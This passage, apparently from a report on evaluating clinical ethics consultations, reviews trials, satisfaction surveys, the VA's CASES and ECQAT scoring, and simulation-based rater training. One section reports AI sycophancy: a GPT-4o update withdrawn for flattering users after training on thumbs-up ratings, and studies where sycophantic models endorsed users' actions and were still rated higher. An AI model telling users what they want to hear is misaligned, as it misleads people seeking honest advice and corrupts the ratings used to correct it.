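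| Andereck | 384 | Five days in intensive care | No difference in medians, among patients who died | 32% / 25% |
| Chen | 62 | Staff requested one | Median 13 days shorter, among all patients | 79% / 72% |

One very long stay can change a mean a great deal while hardly affecting the median. Chen and colleagues also counted survivors. An average of the four results would not describe any particular group of patients.

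The trials tested different services. Andereck and colleagues, whose team included Schneiderman, sent an ethicist to every patient in the consultation group who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. They found no reduction in treatment. The Cochrane reviewers suggest that consultation may work better when there is already a conflict. That is plausible, but the null result could also mean that the earlier effects were partly luck.

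Deaths were easier to combine across the four trials. The risk of dying was 10% higher with consultation, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 23% higher, which is compatible with no effect and with a meaningful increase. Pooled costs were almost the same with and without consultation. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome they assessed. None of the trials measured patients' quality of life, their involvement in decisions, or moral distress, which is the strain on staff who believe they are taking part in something wrong.

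Reviews that include uncontrolled studies have more studies to draw on but the same trouble combining them. Bell and colleagues found 48 studies and sorted their outcomes into five broad domains. Quality was the most common, with 31 studies, and usually meant how useful people had found the consultation. Researchers had asked about usefulness in many different ways, seldom with a validated questionnaire. Bell and colleagues found no consistent method for accounting for the possibility that respondents were really rating whether they liked the recommendation. Staff were the main study population in 29 studies, patients in 7 and relatives in 1.

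*Outcomes of clinical ethics support near the end of life*, a smaller systematic review, covers nine surveys and four interview studies. The survey results were positive overall, but the researchers often gave weak reasons for choosing the outcomes they measured.

Part of the explanation is that an ethics consultation has many parts. Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), in *Do we understand the intervention?*, contrast it with an insulin injection, which clinicians can standardise and whose mechanism they know. A consultation might help because the consultant finds an overlooked document, because a meeting lets a frightened family ask questions, or because an outsider calms a quarrel between two doctors. Each of these would affect a different outcome. Researchers who haven't decided which to expect tend to measure whatever the hospital already records, such as days on a ventilator.

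*Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, published in 2026, still compares lengths of stay, days of ventilator use, and the time from consultation to the withdrawal of life support.

### What Norwegian clinicians found useful

Measuring satisfaction is easier than determining whether a patient's treatment was right, and one of the more careful attempts to measure it comes from Norway. For *The importance of systematic deliberation and stakeholder presence* (2019), Magelssen, Pedersen and colleagues invited all 38 of the country's hospital ethics committees to take part for a year, and 19 accepted. After each consultation, the committee was supposed to fill in a questionnaire and give others to the clinicians, relatives and patients who had attended. The committees held 101 consultations that year, and the researchers received questionnaires about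 64 of them.

On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians rated the meeting 4.82 as a positive experience and 4.96 for the respect the committee showed them. They rated it 3.98 for giving them important new information and lowest, at 2.46, for changing their opinion. Of the 52 clinicians who answered the question about changing their opinion, seven agreed somewhat that it had and none agreed strongly.

The researchers also asked clinicians why they had come and how useful the consultation had been for that purpose. These are some of the answers:

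| Reason for asking | Share of clinicians | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| To get support for their own decision | 60% | 4.78 |
| To have a broad discussion of the case | 93% | 4.50 |
| Disagreement with the patient or family | 27% | 4.33 |
| To get advice about a decision | 64% | 4.32 |
| Disagreement among professionals | 31% | 3.50 |

Respondents rated support for their own decision as the most useful reason on the list. One physician wrote, "I dared to make the decisions I had planned for", although another person had opposed them.

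This can be read favourably. A committee that often overturned clinicians' plans would be more worrying than one that usually found them sound. A doctor who has thought hard about a case may already have the right answer, and may need the confidence to act on it under pressure. Also, nearly half of the consultations were about past cases or general questions, or the committee had not classified them, so there was often no pending decision to change.

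The same numbers would appear, though, if the committees tended to side with the clinicians. Relatives attended 13 consultations and patients attended four. The researchers invited 15 relatives and two patients to fill in the questionnaire, but only three relatives and no patients did, too few to analyse. Magelssen and colleagues themselves raised the possibility of bias, noting that clinicians were very satisfied and seldom changed their views, and that patients and relatives were absent from most discussions of current cases.

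The researchers compared the clinicians' ratings with the committees' ratings of their own work, and the two nearly always matched. They took this as evidence that committees can generally trust their own sense of how a meeting went. The match is good evidence of how both groups felt about the meeting, but a committee and a doctor who both overlooked what the family knew could be equally pleased with the discussion.

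Missing questionnaires may also have raised the scores. A contact person on each committee handed them out but sometimes forgot or missed the meeting, especially in urgent cases. The researchers acknowledged that less successful consultations may have gone unrated as a result. Clinicians rated meetings somewhat higher when the committee followed a set procedure, which is one reason to consider using the procedure as a process standard.

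### What a satisfaction rating measures

In 1996, Ellen Fox and Robert Arnold proposed four outcomes for judging ethics consultation: satisfaction, education, the resolution of conflict, and "ethicality", or whether what happened was ethically right. Chen and colleagues reported that by 2014 nobody had published an instrument for measuring ethicality, and that researchers measured satisfaction most often.

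People may be satisfied with a poor ethics consultation or dissatisfied with a good one, depending on whether they got the decision they wanted. Chen and colleagues give the example of a physician who is pleased because the consultant adopted the physician's own suggestion. They also describe a consultation that is good enough to resolve a conflict but leaves the family unhappy because they wanted a different decision.

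Ratings without a comparison group can also mislead because people can be grateful for a consultation without being any happier with the care. In their trials, Schneiderman and colleagues asked only people who had received a consultation whether it was helpful, since the others had nothing to rate. Andereck and colleagues instead asked both groups about the patient's care as a whole. Among patients and those speaking for them, 75% of the consultation group rated it highly, compared with 84% of the usual-care group. Staff ratings were slightly higher in the consultation group, and neither difference was statistically significant.

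The Cochrane reviewers offer two explanations for the lower ratings from families. Consultants tend to arrive when a situation is already painful, which may lower a family's rating. Or the service, which the hospital provides, may be better at satisfying the hospital's own staff. More surveys of staff will not distinguish between these explanations. *The VALUE Study* (2026), which asked how an Italian hospital should evaluate its ethics service, interviewed 28 people, all of them health professionals.

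Ratings are still worth collecting for some purposes. Only the participants can report whether they felt able to speak, and a service that people dislike will stop getting requests. Hospitals can also act on specific complaints, such as those from some of the Norwegian clinicians that the case had been presented in a biased way, that a few people had dominated the meeting, or that the committee was too slow for the decision they faced.

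Researchers could also learn more by separating satisfaction from agreement. In the 2003 trial, more relatives said they would ask for a consultation again than said they agreed with the decision, so some must have valued the process despite disliking its result. Their view of whether the consultant was fair is better evidence than the view of someone who got what they wanted. An evaluator could report ratings from people who disagreed with the outcome separately, and check whether they include families.

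### Approval ratings for AI advice

Much of the evidence that language models give good moral advice has the same form. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice on dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. Some of the advice was Appiah's, and some came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

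Unlike the Norwegian clinicians, these raters were judging advice about other people's dilemmas, which gave them an advantage because they had no decision of their own to defend. But they could not find out what happened to anyone who took the advice, and most had no training in judging an ethical argument. The study measured how good the advice seemed, as the word "perceived" in its title indicates. A clear and sympathetic answer can seem good even if it leaves out the fact that should decide the case.

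Expert raters should notice more. In *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics* (2024), Balas, Wadden and colleagues asked six ethicists to rate answers by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to eight medical ethics cases. The answers averaged 4.1 out of 5, scoring highest on clarity and lowest on depth and acceptability. The ethicists commented that the model could identify the main issues but missed nuances and misapplied some moral principles.

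The ethicists also disagreed about the scores. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of rating reliability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.54. An average from six raters and eight cases is weak evidence of how a model would do on a hospital's next case, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The low reliability is the more lasting result, because a newer model would not make the ethicists agree on what counts as a deep or acceptable answer.

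A flawed rating can do more damage when developers use it as a reward than when researchers use it once to describe a model, because training changes the model to raise the rating. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

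OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as a satisfaction survey. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company released it because of the favourable results.

Sycophancy matters especially for moral advice because people often ask about conflicts they are part of. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the model that gave worse advice.

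In the directive case, the person asking a model for advice might be the daughter who wants treatment to continue. She would probably rate an answer that supported her higher than a question about what her mother had meant by signing the directive. Her mother is unconscious and cannot rate either response.

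## The Veterans Affairs method for scoring consultation records

Satisfaction ratings and days of treatment don't show whether a consultant reasoned well. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has tried to assess the reasoning more directly. Its ethics centre, which is responsible for consultation services at about 150 hospitals, wrote a standard procedure for consultations and later developed a method for scoring the written records.

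In *Ethics center to standardize ethics consultations*, Ellen Fox of the VA centre explained that there had been standards for consultants but none for consultations. Hundreds of people helped the centre draft some over several years. In Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*, Kenneth Berkowitz, the centre's chief of ethics consultation, added that the VA also needed standards because it could not assess how well all its hospitals were doing if each worked in its own way.

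### The five steps of CASES

The VA calls its consultation procedure CASES, which stands for clarify, assemble, synthesize, explain and support. *Ethics Consultation*, a primer for VA staff by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues, compares it to the set format clinicians use to take a patient's history. The primer requires it for every active case, even those that look simple, because the first account a consultant hears may be incomplete or wrong.

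In the directive case, the patient's doctor might call the service because the family objects to stopping treatment. To clarify the request, the consultant first checks that the doctor wants help with uncertainty or conflict about values. If the doctor only wanted to know whether the family could sue, the consultant would refer the question to a lawyer. The consultant also asks how urgent the case is, what the staff have already tried, and what kind of help the doctor wants. *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Sample* (2007), a model record for VA consultants, has a checklist for the kind of help requested. In the sample, the boxes for a forum for discussion, conflict resolution and an explanation of options are checked, and the box for a recommendation about care is blank.

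The consultant then writes down the ethics question, which Fox and colleagues think may be the hardest and most important part of a consultation. As a template, they suggest asking which decisions or actions are ethically justifiable given some uncertainty or conflict about values. For the directive case, the consultant might write, "Given the conflict between the patient's written instructions and her family's wish to continue treatment, is it ethically justifiable to withdraw life support?" A question about autonomy and beneficence might be too abstract to help the people involved. The wording can also favour one side, as it would if the consultant left out the directive and asked only whether the hospital may overrule a grieving family.

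Next, the consultant gathers the medical facts, the preferences and interests of the patient and of other people involved, and relevant ethics knowledge, such as law, policy and published guidance. The consultant should visit the patient, even though she is unconscious, and read the directive itself instead of relying on someone's description. The consultant should also interview the relatives, and might hear from the daughter that her mother later spoke of wanting "every chance". Two independent accounts of a patient's wishes carry more weight than one, so the consultant would ask whether anyone else had heard the patient say something similar. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they learn first, so a consultant who started with the directive should deliberately consider whether the patient changed her mind.

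Doctors sometimes present value judgments as medical facts. If a doctor calls further treatment "futile", the consultant should ask whether the doctor means that it wouldn't keep the patient alive or that life in the patient's condition isn't worth prolonging. Once the information is complete, the consultant returns to the ethics question and may rewrite it. In the directive case, the central uncertainty might now be whether the directive still expresses what the patient wanted.

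To synthesize the information, the consultant works through arguments and counterarguments and helps the people involved to deliberate. This may require a formal meeting, but the primer advises against holding one in every case, because meetings take time to arrange and can intimidate relatives. The consultant must also identify who should make the decision. Under VA policy, an authorised surrogate must follow the patient's preferences if known, and otherwise act in her best interests. Staff should generally honour the surrogate's decision and challenge it only in the rare cases where it clearly goes against the patient's earlier wishes, values or best interests. If the daughter is the surrogate and the directive is the only evidence of her mother's wishes, her request to continue treatment looks like one of those cases. It is much less clear that she is going against those wishes if two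 relatives remember the later remark.

The consultant should also look for options nobody has proposed, such as continuing treatment for a week while the consultant speaks to the patient's friends. If the decision-maker insists on an option the consultant considers unjustifiable, the consultant should inform someone senior enough to intervene. If people still disagree about which justifiable option to choose, the consultant should recommend a plan and ways to deal with the remaining concerns.

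To explain the synthesis, the consultant tells the participants what happened and what the plan is, and writes a note in the patient's health record. The note should include the ethics question, the information and its sources, a summary of the analysis, the options considered, and the recommendations. The service also keeps its own fuller record, which can include comments that don't belong in the patient's record, such as those about the power dynamics in a meeting.

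Finally, the consultant supports the process by finding out later whether people followed the plan and, if not, why. The service should also review its own work, survey the participants, and look for underlying problems in the hospital. Berkowitz gave the example of intensive care staff who might repeatedly request consultations because they don't learn about patients' directives until a week into treatment. Such a hospital needs a better way to find directives on the first day.

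CASES is mostly a process standard. Adler and Boyd, the invented consultants who disagreed about the directive case, could complete every step and still make opposite recommendations. Chen, who agreed with Adler but ignored what the daughter had reported, would not have completed the synthesis step. But the primer rules out some conclusions. Staff may not overrule a capable patient's refusal of treatment except in rare circumstances such as a public health emergency, and a doctor may not decline to offer life support just because the doctor thinks the patient's quality of life is very poor.

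### From a procedure to a score

A consultant can go through all five steps and still reason badly, so the VA also needed a way to assess the content of a consultation. Berkowitz thought the only way was to have experts read the record and apply a standard rubric. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues described the resulting tool, ECQAT, in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool* (2016). They identified the key elements of a good consultation, wrote scoring criteria and guidelines for training raters, and ran preliminary tests.

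The table lists the four elements, the purposes the developers gave them, and an invented example of how each could go wrong in the directive case.

| Element of the record | Purpose | Possible weakness in the directive case |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics question | Focuses the consultation | Asks only whether the hospital may overrule the family |
| Consultation-specific information | Informs the analysis | Describes the directive but omits the daughter's report |
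| Ethical analysis | Justifies the conclusions or recommendations | Appeals to autonomy without asking what the patient would want |
| Conclusions or recommendations | Promote ethical practice where there was uncertainty or conflict | Suggests "further discussion" without naming who should arrange it |

The rater then places the whole record at one of four levels. *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018) describes level 4 as strong and level 1 as poor, and counts levels 3 and 4 as acceptable.

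Raters set the level by judging the record as a whole, not by adding up points for the four elements. Berkowitz said this reflects how much the elements depend on one another. Suppose a record contains a clear question, accurate information, a careful argument that the directive no longer expresses the patient's wishes, and a practical plan for withdrawing treatment. Each part might earn full marks on its own, but the plan contradicts the argument, and a holistic rater can mark the whole record down for that. The rater can also fail a record for omitting one vital fact, even if a weighted sum would have passed it.

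The disadvantage is that raters must decide for themselves how serious each flaw is. One rater might treat the omission of the daughter's report as fatal, while another might see it as a gap in an otherwise strong record. The consultant also can't learn what to improve from a single level unless the rater explains which elements were weak.

### Fine scales and agreement

The VA adopted a four-point scale instead of a six-point one because raters have more opportunities to disagree when a scale has more levels, according to Magnus's editorial *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, in the same journal issue as the ECQAT paper. Magnus reported that inter-rater reliability was still only 43% with four levels. It rose to 74%, which Magnus considered reasonable, when raters only had to pass or fail a record.

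Magnus does not name the statistic behind these percentages, and the abstract of the developers' paper gives no reliability figures. They are probably raw agreement, since researchers usually report kappa as a decimal. If so, they include agreement that would have occurred by chance. Suppose two raters each pass 60% of records. By chance, they would both pass a record 36% of the time and both fail it 16% of the time, so chance agreement would be 52%. Kappa would then be:

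(0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.46

If each rater passed 80% of records, kappa would be only 0.19.

At the 60% pass rate, agreement looks weaker on the four-level scale than on the pass-or-fail scale. If the raters placed 20% of records at each of the two lower levels and 30% at each of the two upper levels, chance agreement would be 26%, and 43% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.23. In this example, kappa doubles when the scale is reduced to pass or fail, so chance does not fully explain the improvement.

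Some disagreements between raters disappear when the levels are merged into pass and fail. For example, two raters who give a record a 3 and a 4 both pass it. If Magnus's percentages are raw agreement on the same set of ratings, such disagreements made up 31% of the comparisons, and in another 26% one rater passed a record that the other failed. Disagreements over whether a record passes matter most if a hospital uses the score to decide whether a consultation was good enough.

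A pass-or-fail score also hides progress. If coaching raises a consultant's records from level 1 to level 2, every record still fails. A hospital could instead keep the four levels and average them over many records, so that random errors would partly cancel out. But most American services handle so few cases that collecting enough records would take many years. Averaging also cannot correct for a rater who is consistently stricter than others.

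Researchers outside the VA have since tried the tool. In *Quality Assessment of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nadolny, Nowak and colleagues (2021) applied ECQAT to 21 consultation records, taking an average of 11 minutes for each. The case information, ethical analysis and recommendations were the hardest parts to assess. Raters could score these parts differently because they expected different amounts of detail. In some records, it was unclear where the analysis ended and the recommendations began.

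### Training raters to match the experts

Magnus thought the VA's experience showed that training could make raters more consistent. The VA later tested a short course of six online sessions, for which Pearlman and colleagues recruited 28 ethics consultants. In each session, the participants and teachers reviewed, rated and discussed one or two consultation records. The researchers compared the participants' ratings with scores experts had established, and aimed for a match at least 80% of the time.

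Participants became more accurate with practice, whatever the quality of the records. They were generally better at separating acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at choosing the exact level. They were also more accurate with ratings of "strong" or "poor" than with the levels in between. Participants were highly satisfied with the course, but only a minority reached the target. The researchers suggested that the course might need more sessions or a different design.

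Part of this pattern would appear even if the raters had little skill. Someone guessing between two categories will be right more often than someone guessing among four. A rater can also score a level 2 record too high or too low, but can only score a level 1 record too high.

The small number of records makes it hard to judge individual participants. At one or two records per session, each person would have rated between six and twelve. If the target applied to ten of them, a rater with a true accuracy of 80% would get at least eight right only about two thirds of the time, and a rater with a true accuracy of 60% would do so about one time in six. Some participants may therefore have met or missed the target by luck.

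The target is less demanding than it sounds. If two raters each match the experts' passes and fails on 80% of records, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree with each other on only 68%, because both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Actual agreement would probably be somewhat higher, since raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult records.

A participant whose scores match the experts' may have learned to recognise good ethical reasoning, or may only have learned what those experts like. The course could have taught either, because the teachers discussed the records with the participants. If the experts gave too little weight to what patients say after signing a directive, participants could learn to do the same, and their measured accuracy would still go up.

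Researchers could test this by asking experienced ethicists who had never used ECQAT to rank the same records. They could also plant errors, so that the right answer does not depend on the experts' taste. For example, they could edit a good record of the directive case so that its summary of the directive contradicts the passage it quotes, then check whether trained raters notice the contradiction more often than untrained ones.

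### What the record leaves out

ECQAT raters see only the written record of a consultation. In the directive case, the consultant might hold a half-hour meeting in which the doctor does most of the talking and the daughter barely speaks. The note could still truthfully report that the consultant met the family, what the daughter remembered, and why the consultant recommended stopping treatment, and a rater might give it a 4. Another consultant might spend two hours helping the same family understand the directive, then write a three-line note that gets a 1.

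Nadolny and colleagues make a similar objection. They point out that the tool does not cover communication, which may be the core of an ethics consultation. They also found that scores depended strongly on the format of the record, since some institutions write a brief overview of the results and others a detailed account. *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes* describes three published ways to structure a note, which cover similar topics in different orders. Differences in ECQAT scores between hospitals could therefore reflect their documentation habits.

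The VA's rules reduce this problem. CASES requires a full note, so a very short one doesn't follow the procedure. VA consultants also enter their cases in a database called ECWeb, which Berkowitz said reinforces the use of CASES. The prompts remind consultants to consider each element, but they can also help a careless consultant write something under every heading. The primer directs comments about power dynamics to the service's internal records, so a rater who saw only the patient's chart might never learn that the doctor had dominated the meeting.

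Consultants also usually write the note after giving their advice, when they can tidy up the reasoning. The argument in a record may have played no part in the recommendation. Similarly, the reasoning a language model writes may not be what produced its decision.

Berkowitz tells people who think it unfair to judge a consultation from its record that much of health care quality is already judged this way. This is a reasonable reply about fairness, since it holds ethics consultants to the same rule as other clinicians. It gives less support to the validity of the scores because, as the ASBH draft noted, nobody has connected the standard steps of an ethics consultation with better results.

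Besides scoring records, VA staff visit hospitals and talk to managers, clinicians, patients and families about how the ethics programme works. Berkowitz gave Relias Media the example of a service with expert consultants in a hospital where a surgeon routinely discourages nurses from requesting consultations. Scoring records would not reveal that problem, because consultations that never happen leave no records. Observing a real or simulated meeting would show more about how a consultant treats people, but it takes longer than reading a note.

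Colleagues can also use records to question a consultant directly. *The use of an online comment system in clinical ethics consultation* examined all 159 adult consultations that one institution recorded between January 2011 and May 2015. Colleagues commented on the case in 89% of them and on the written record in 72%. In 37%, somebody responded to another person's comment. A consultant who left out the daughter's report can explain why in such an exchange, but a score gives no chance to do so. The comments may have been gentle, though, since colleagues expressed approval or agreement in 87% of the consultations.

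Some Dutch practitioners have avoided scoring altogether. *Lessons learned from implementing a responsive quality assessment of clinical ethics support* (van Baarle, Potma and colleagues, 2019) studies a project in which pairs of practitioners from two health care organisations visited a third and wrote a report on its ethics services. Ten organisations completed the project. The visitors used a list of quality characteristics to start discussions, not as a set of rules. Most of the ten participants interviewed disliked the idea of an audit, which they associated with having to comply with a framework that might not fit their work. One said that a score list would not do justice to what happens in practice.

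Participants reported benefits such as new activities and more recognition from managers. But every visitor belonged to an organisation that other participants would assess, and one participant said that a positive report helped the service ask its board for more. Both are reasons for visitors to be lenient. The researchers suggested more intensive guidance to make the assessments more critical. Such visits may improve a service, but they do not give a hospital a way to compare one consultation with another.

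### Whether the scores predict anything else

In 2016, Magnus called for research on how ECQAT scores relate to outcomes and to other ways of assessing consultations. No published study appears to have linked the scores to an independent measure of quality. In *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations* (2020), Yoon, Ong and colleagues reviewed 104 articles published between 1992 and 2019 and found that assessment methods were piecemeal, with no shared minimum standards.

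The VA seems to have had much of the material for such a study. By the time Berkowitz spoke to Relias Media, ECWeb held records of more than 18,000 consultations, and over five years participants had given feedback on more than a third of all VA consultations. In over three quarters of these evaluations, participants reported that the consultant had made recommendations and that people had followed them. Berkowitz took this as strong evidence that the consultations had an impact. It shows influence, at least in the cases with feedback, but people can follow bad advice too. A correlation between ECQAT scores and satisfaction would have the same weakness as satisfaction itself.

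A better test would compare the scores with facts that the raters could not see. For a random sample of recent consultations, researchers could have an independent ethicist who had not read the records interview the staff and relatives and examine any directives. The ethicist would list the facts that should have affected the advice, and the researchers would check how many of them the consultant had found and considered. If consultants missed these facts about as often in consultations with level 4 records as in those with level 2 records, the scores would mostly reflect how well consultants write.

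Until somebody does this, using the score for coaching and improvement is easier to justify than using it to decide who may practise. The developers suggest using the four elements to guide case discussions and train consultants, and reviewing random samples of records to find weaknesses. In a coaching session, a consultant who disagrees with a rating can explain what happened at the bedside, and the rater can change the rating.

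## Testing the consultant: simulations, portfolios and certification

Written records leave out much of a consultation, so American ethicists have also tried to test the consultants themselves through simulated meetings, portfolios of past work and a written exam.

One practical reason to test ethics consultants is that their training varies so much. As the field developed, most people learned by shadowing another consultant, according to *Ethicists Strive to Make Training for Consults More Consistent* (2022). A fellowship of one or two years is now the gold standard, but there are few places, and some consultants have had no training at all.

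### Knowledge, skills and attributes

Testing consultants requires an account of what a competent one can do, and in the United States that account usually comes from ASBH. According to the society, the third edition of its *Core Competencies* shifts the focus from the consultation to the consultant's skills, knowledge and attributes. ASBH's 2024 review draft lists these in detail. The table gives a few from each group, with invented examples of how they might matter in the directive case.

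| Group | Examples from the draft | In the directive case, the consultant... |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ethical theory, health law, hospital policy, beliefs of local communities | Knows who may legally speak for an unconscious patient |
| Assessment and analysis skills | Identifying the conflict of values, evaluating arguments for and against each option | Sees that the daughter's report may cast doubt on the directive |
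| Process skills | Running a formal meeting, documenting the consultation | Ends the meeting with a date for each agreed task |
| Interpersonal skills | Listening well, representing everyone's views fairly | Describes the daughter's view to the doctor in terms she would accept |
| Attributes | Honesty, humility, courage to address power dynamics | Stops the doctor from dominating the meeting |

The draft distinguishes basic and advanced levels of each kind of knowledge and skill. One skill is identifying and justifying a range of ethically acceptable options. At the basic level, a consultant can list the options, which in the directive case might be to stop treatment now, continue it, or continue for a week while someone looks into the later remark. At the advanced level, the consultant can also weigh the options and give an ethical reason for each.

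Every member of a consultation team must reach at least the basic level in every competency, and at least one member must reach the advanced level in each. A philosopher who argues well but runs meetings only adequately can work with a social worker who runs them expertly. Consultants who work alone have no colleagues to make up for their weaknesses, so they must reach the advanced level in all of them. This complicates testing individuals, because a person's score does not show what their colleagues can do.

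The attributes are not divided into levels, and every member must have all of them. They are the hardest part of the list to test. A candidate can explain in an essay why courage matters and still say nothing when a senior surgeon talks over a patient's daughter. ASBH's draft recommends including attributes in performance evaluations, where the evaluator may at least have seen the consultant at work.

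### Marking a simulated meeting

*Developing an Evaluation Tool for Assessing Clinical Ethics Consultation Skills* (2016) proposed using simulated cases to assess consultants' interpersonal skills and introduced a tool for doing so, Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES). Ethicists at Loyola University Chicago created ACES in 2014, drawing on the ASBH competencies and a Department of Veterans Affairs self-assessment form. A rater watches a consultant conduct a simulated meeting, live or on video, and marks each expected behaviour "done", "not done" or "done incorrectly".

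Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* defines the three marks for every item. Here are three of the items from the opening scene, with the definitions paraphrased:

| Item | Done | Not done | Done incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have each party introduce themselves" | Asks everyone | Asks nobody | Asks some people but not others |
| "Explain the purpose of the consult" | Tells people why they are there | Assumes that they know | Gives an incomplete or inaccurate explanation |
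| "Correct errant expectations of ethics consultant's role as needed" | Explains that the role is to facilitate and inform, without directing or taking sides | Ignores a remark such as "You'll back me up on this, right?" | Corrects the mistake only in part |

Raters should agree more easily on many of these items than on the quality of a written argument, which ECQAT raters have to judge. Two people watching the same video will seldom disagree about whether the consultant asked everyone to introduce themselves. The third item needs more interpretation, because the rater must first decide whether anyone misunderstood the consultant's role.

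The "done incorrectly" mark can flag a one-sided consultation. *Ethicists Strive to Make Training for Consults More Consistent* gives the example of a trainee who asks the medical team about their values and expectations but not the patient or the person speaking for the patient. In the directive case, a consultant would get the same mark for listening to the doctor's concerns at length but never asking the daughter what her mother cared about.

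The same mark also covers both omissions and errors. A consultant who explains the purpose of the meeting too briefly gets the same mark as one who tells the family that the purpose is to change their minds. This does little harm in coaching, where the rater can explain what went wrong, but it makes a total score harder to interpret.

Some of a consultant's marks depend on what the other participants say. The item on gathering the facts of the case counts as done if participants volunteer the information. This is reasonable, since consultants shouldn't have to ask for something they have just heard, but it gives a consultant with a talkative team credit for information that another consultant would have to ask for.

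The item about the consultant's role also touches on the old argument over recommendations. A rater who read "not directive" strictly could mark a consultant down for telling the family to expect a recommendation, even when ASBH would allow one.

### Recognising good practice and doing it

Loyola also built a website where people learn to use ACES. They watch filmed consultations, mark what the consultant does, and get written and video feedback on how well their marks match those of expert raters. The developers then had to decide how many matches were enough.

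For one of the films, an end-of-life case called the Futility Case, Wasson, Adams and colleagues, in *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation?*, describe how a panel set the cut-score. The panel used a version of the Angoff method, which turns expert judgments about individual items into a pass mark. Its members watched the film and estimated, for each of the 31 items, the probability that a minimally competent consultant would mark it correctly. They then adjusted their estimates after seeing data from 31 pilot users. The calculation is simple:

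cut-score = number of items × average estimated probability

Suppose the panel estimated that a minimally competent consultant had a 95%, 80% and 65% chance of answering three items correctly. The average is 80%, so that consultant would get 2.4 of the three right on average. The panel's actual average across all 31 items was also 80%, which gives an expected score of 24.8, and the panel set the cut-score at 24.

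The method requires experts to state what they expect for each item, but the passing score still depends on whom they imagine as a minimally competent consultant. A panel with an average estimate of 70% would have set it at about 22, and one with an average of 90% at about 28.

A user can get any seven of the 31 items wrong and still pass, so a good total can hide a vital error, as Donabedian warned. The result also depends on the choice of film. If the consultant on screen did 24 of the 31 things properly, a user who marked every item "done" would pass without noticing any of the consultant's mistakes.

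More importantly, the score measures how well users judge somebody else. A user earns a point for noticing that the filmed consultant ignored the daughter. Including the daughter in a real meeting is harder, especially if she is crying and the doctor has another patient waiting. Wasson and colleagues describe the aim as recognising competent and incompetent skills, and say applying the cut-score to the live training of consultants needs further investigation.

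A hospital should not simply reuse the website's minimum score of 24 to judge a consultant's own performance, because the two tasks may need different minimums. A perfect score on the website means that the user agreed with the experts about everything, including what the filmed consultant did badly. A perfect score in a simulated meeting would mean that the consultant did all 31 things well.

Recognition is still worth teaching. Someone who cannot see on video that a family has had no chance to speak is unlikely to notice it while running a meeting. The films also make criticism easier. Loyola University Chicago's *Ethics Consult Skills* quotes Mark Repenshek, an ethics director at the health system Ascension, as saying that committee members could assess a consultation without feeling they were judging their peers.

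Loyola also tests performance by having trained raters use ACES to score students in its graduate courses as they conduct simulated consultations. This is closer to the real task, but the students know they are being watched and can learn what the raters look for. They may introduce everyone in the simulation but forget to do so on a busy ward.

Researchers could test how closely the two abilities are related by having the same people mark the films and then run a simulated meeting, judged by raters who had not seen their website scores. If people who scored 25 ran meetings no better than people who scored 20, passing would be weak evidence that someone can run a meeting well. Language models can show a similar gap, and some write better rubrics for moral problems than answers to them.

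### Portfolios of past work

Unlike a simulation, a portfolio contains real work. Before ASBH introduced an exam, it developed quality attestation, in which consultants submitted portfolios and trained raters evaluated them. Fins, Kodish and colleagues (2016) reported on the first 23 portfolios in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*. They found the approach feasible, with a "reasonably wide distribution of scores", and considered it a significant step towards certification.

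Portfolios let raters look for patterns across cases, which they can't do when scoring a single record. A consultant who sided with the doctors in one dispute may have had good reasons. If the consultant sided with them in every dispute and gave the families' reasons one line each time, a rater would have grounds for concern. But candidates who choose their own cases will probably leave out the ones that went badly.

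The wide spread of scores is mildly encouraging, because if all 23 portfolios had received nearly the same score, the method could not have distinguished good consultants from poor ones. But scores can also vary because some raters are stricter, some candidates write better, or some hospitals have more interesting cases. To separate these explanations, several raters would have to score the same portfolios independently.

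A pass mark makes the question of reliability urgent. The usual measure of how far a person's score is likely to stray from their long-run average is the standard error of measurement:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose that portfolio scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that the pass mark is 60. A consultant who would average 65 across many sets of raters deserves to pass. If reliability is 0.90, the standard error is about 3.2 points, and the consultant has roughly a 6% chance of failing. The six ethicists who rated GPT-4's answers had a reliability of only 0.54. At that level, the standard error is about 6.8 points and the chance of failing rises to 23%.

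Setting a pass mark before measuring reliability is risky, because nobody can say how many competent candidates it will reject or how many incompetent ones it will let through. A pilot with 23 portfolios could give only a rough estimate of either. The risk is smaller if raters use portfolios for feedback, since a candidate who gets a harsh score can still learn from the comments.

### The certification exam

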